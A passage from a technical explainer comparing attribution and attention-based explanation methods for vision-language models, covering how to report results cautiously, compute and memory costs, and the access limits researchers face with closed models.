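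The developer could word the result like this: "In this model, integrated gradients ranked patches better than rollout for questions about printed text, by 0.050 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.062), and the order was the same with all three replacements. For questions about objects, the size of rollout's lead depended on the replacement, so we draw no conclusion. Integrated gradients ranked words better. The combined test showed no clear difference."

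The comparison covers one explainer of each kind in one model, so it does not show that gradient-based explanations are more faithful than attention-based ones in general. Other attention-based explainers keep information that rollout discards, and a different reference input could change the result for integrated gradients.

### Cost and access

The explainers differ greatly in how many runs of the model they need and in what they need to read from it:

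| Explainer | Runs per explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights |
| 2021 method | 1 forward, 1 backward | Attention weights and gradients |
| AttnLRP, memory-saving version | 2 forward, 1 backward | The model's internal operations |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Gradients |
| Occlusion, 8-by-8 grid | 65 forward | Output probabilities |
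| Greedy search | About 4,000 forward | Output probabilities |

Memory use matters as well as the number of runs, because a backward pass has to store intermediate results. Gu and colleagues measured time and memory on 100 RePOPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-CAM took 15.4 seconds and 37.1 GB per question, and IGOS++ took 22.5 seconds and 93.9 GB. A direct search for a single TRACE mask, which uses only forward runs, took 22.3 seconds and 13.4 GB. Memory-saving code brought the two gradient-based explainers down to 16.3 and 18.9 GB, so much of the difference in memory came from how they were implemented. Attention weights can also take extra work to obtain. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't keep them by default, so Ky and colleagues had to change its attention code to save them.

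Testing the maps usually takes more computation than making them. In the invented comparison, integrated gradients takes 30,000 forward and backward passes for 600 questions, and rollout takes 600 forward passes. With ten steps per curve, three image replacements and two word replacements, the single-modality tests take 240,000 forward passes for the two explainers and two controls (random and centre-weighted). The synergistic faithfulness score takes $6K+2$ passes per map for $K$ steps, which adds about 149,000. At the speed Ky and colleagues report (11 seconds for 62 passes), all these tests would take about 19 hours on one graphics processor. Their benchmark, with three models and nine explainers including the random control, took about 300 hours.

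Researchers outside the companies that build closed frontier models can't compare rollout with integrated gradients on them, whatever their budget, because they don't have access to the models' attention weights and gradients. Published comparisons therefore use open models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters and occasionally around 30 billion. Their results may not carry over to much larger models. In *AnswerMap*, raw attention matched the model's pointing much better at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion, even within one model family.

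Removal tests and explainers that rely on them need less access, because they use only the probability of the answer. Some commercial interfaces provide it, and *AnswerMap* used one to explain a closed model. If an interface returns only text, a researcher can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times. But estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 answers. A deletion curve with ten steps would then need about 3,840 requests for one question and one map.
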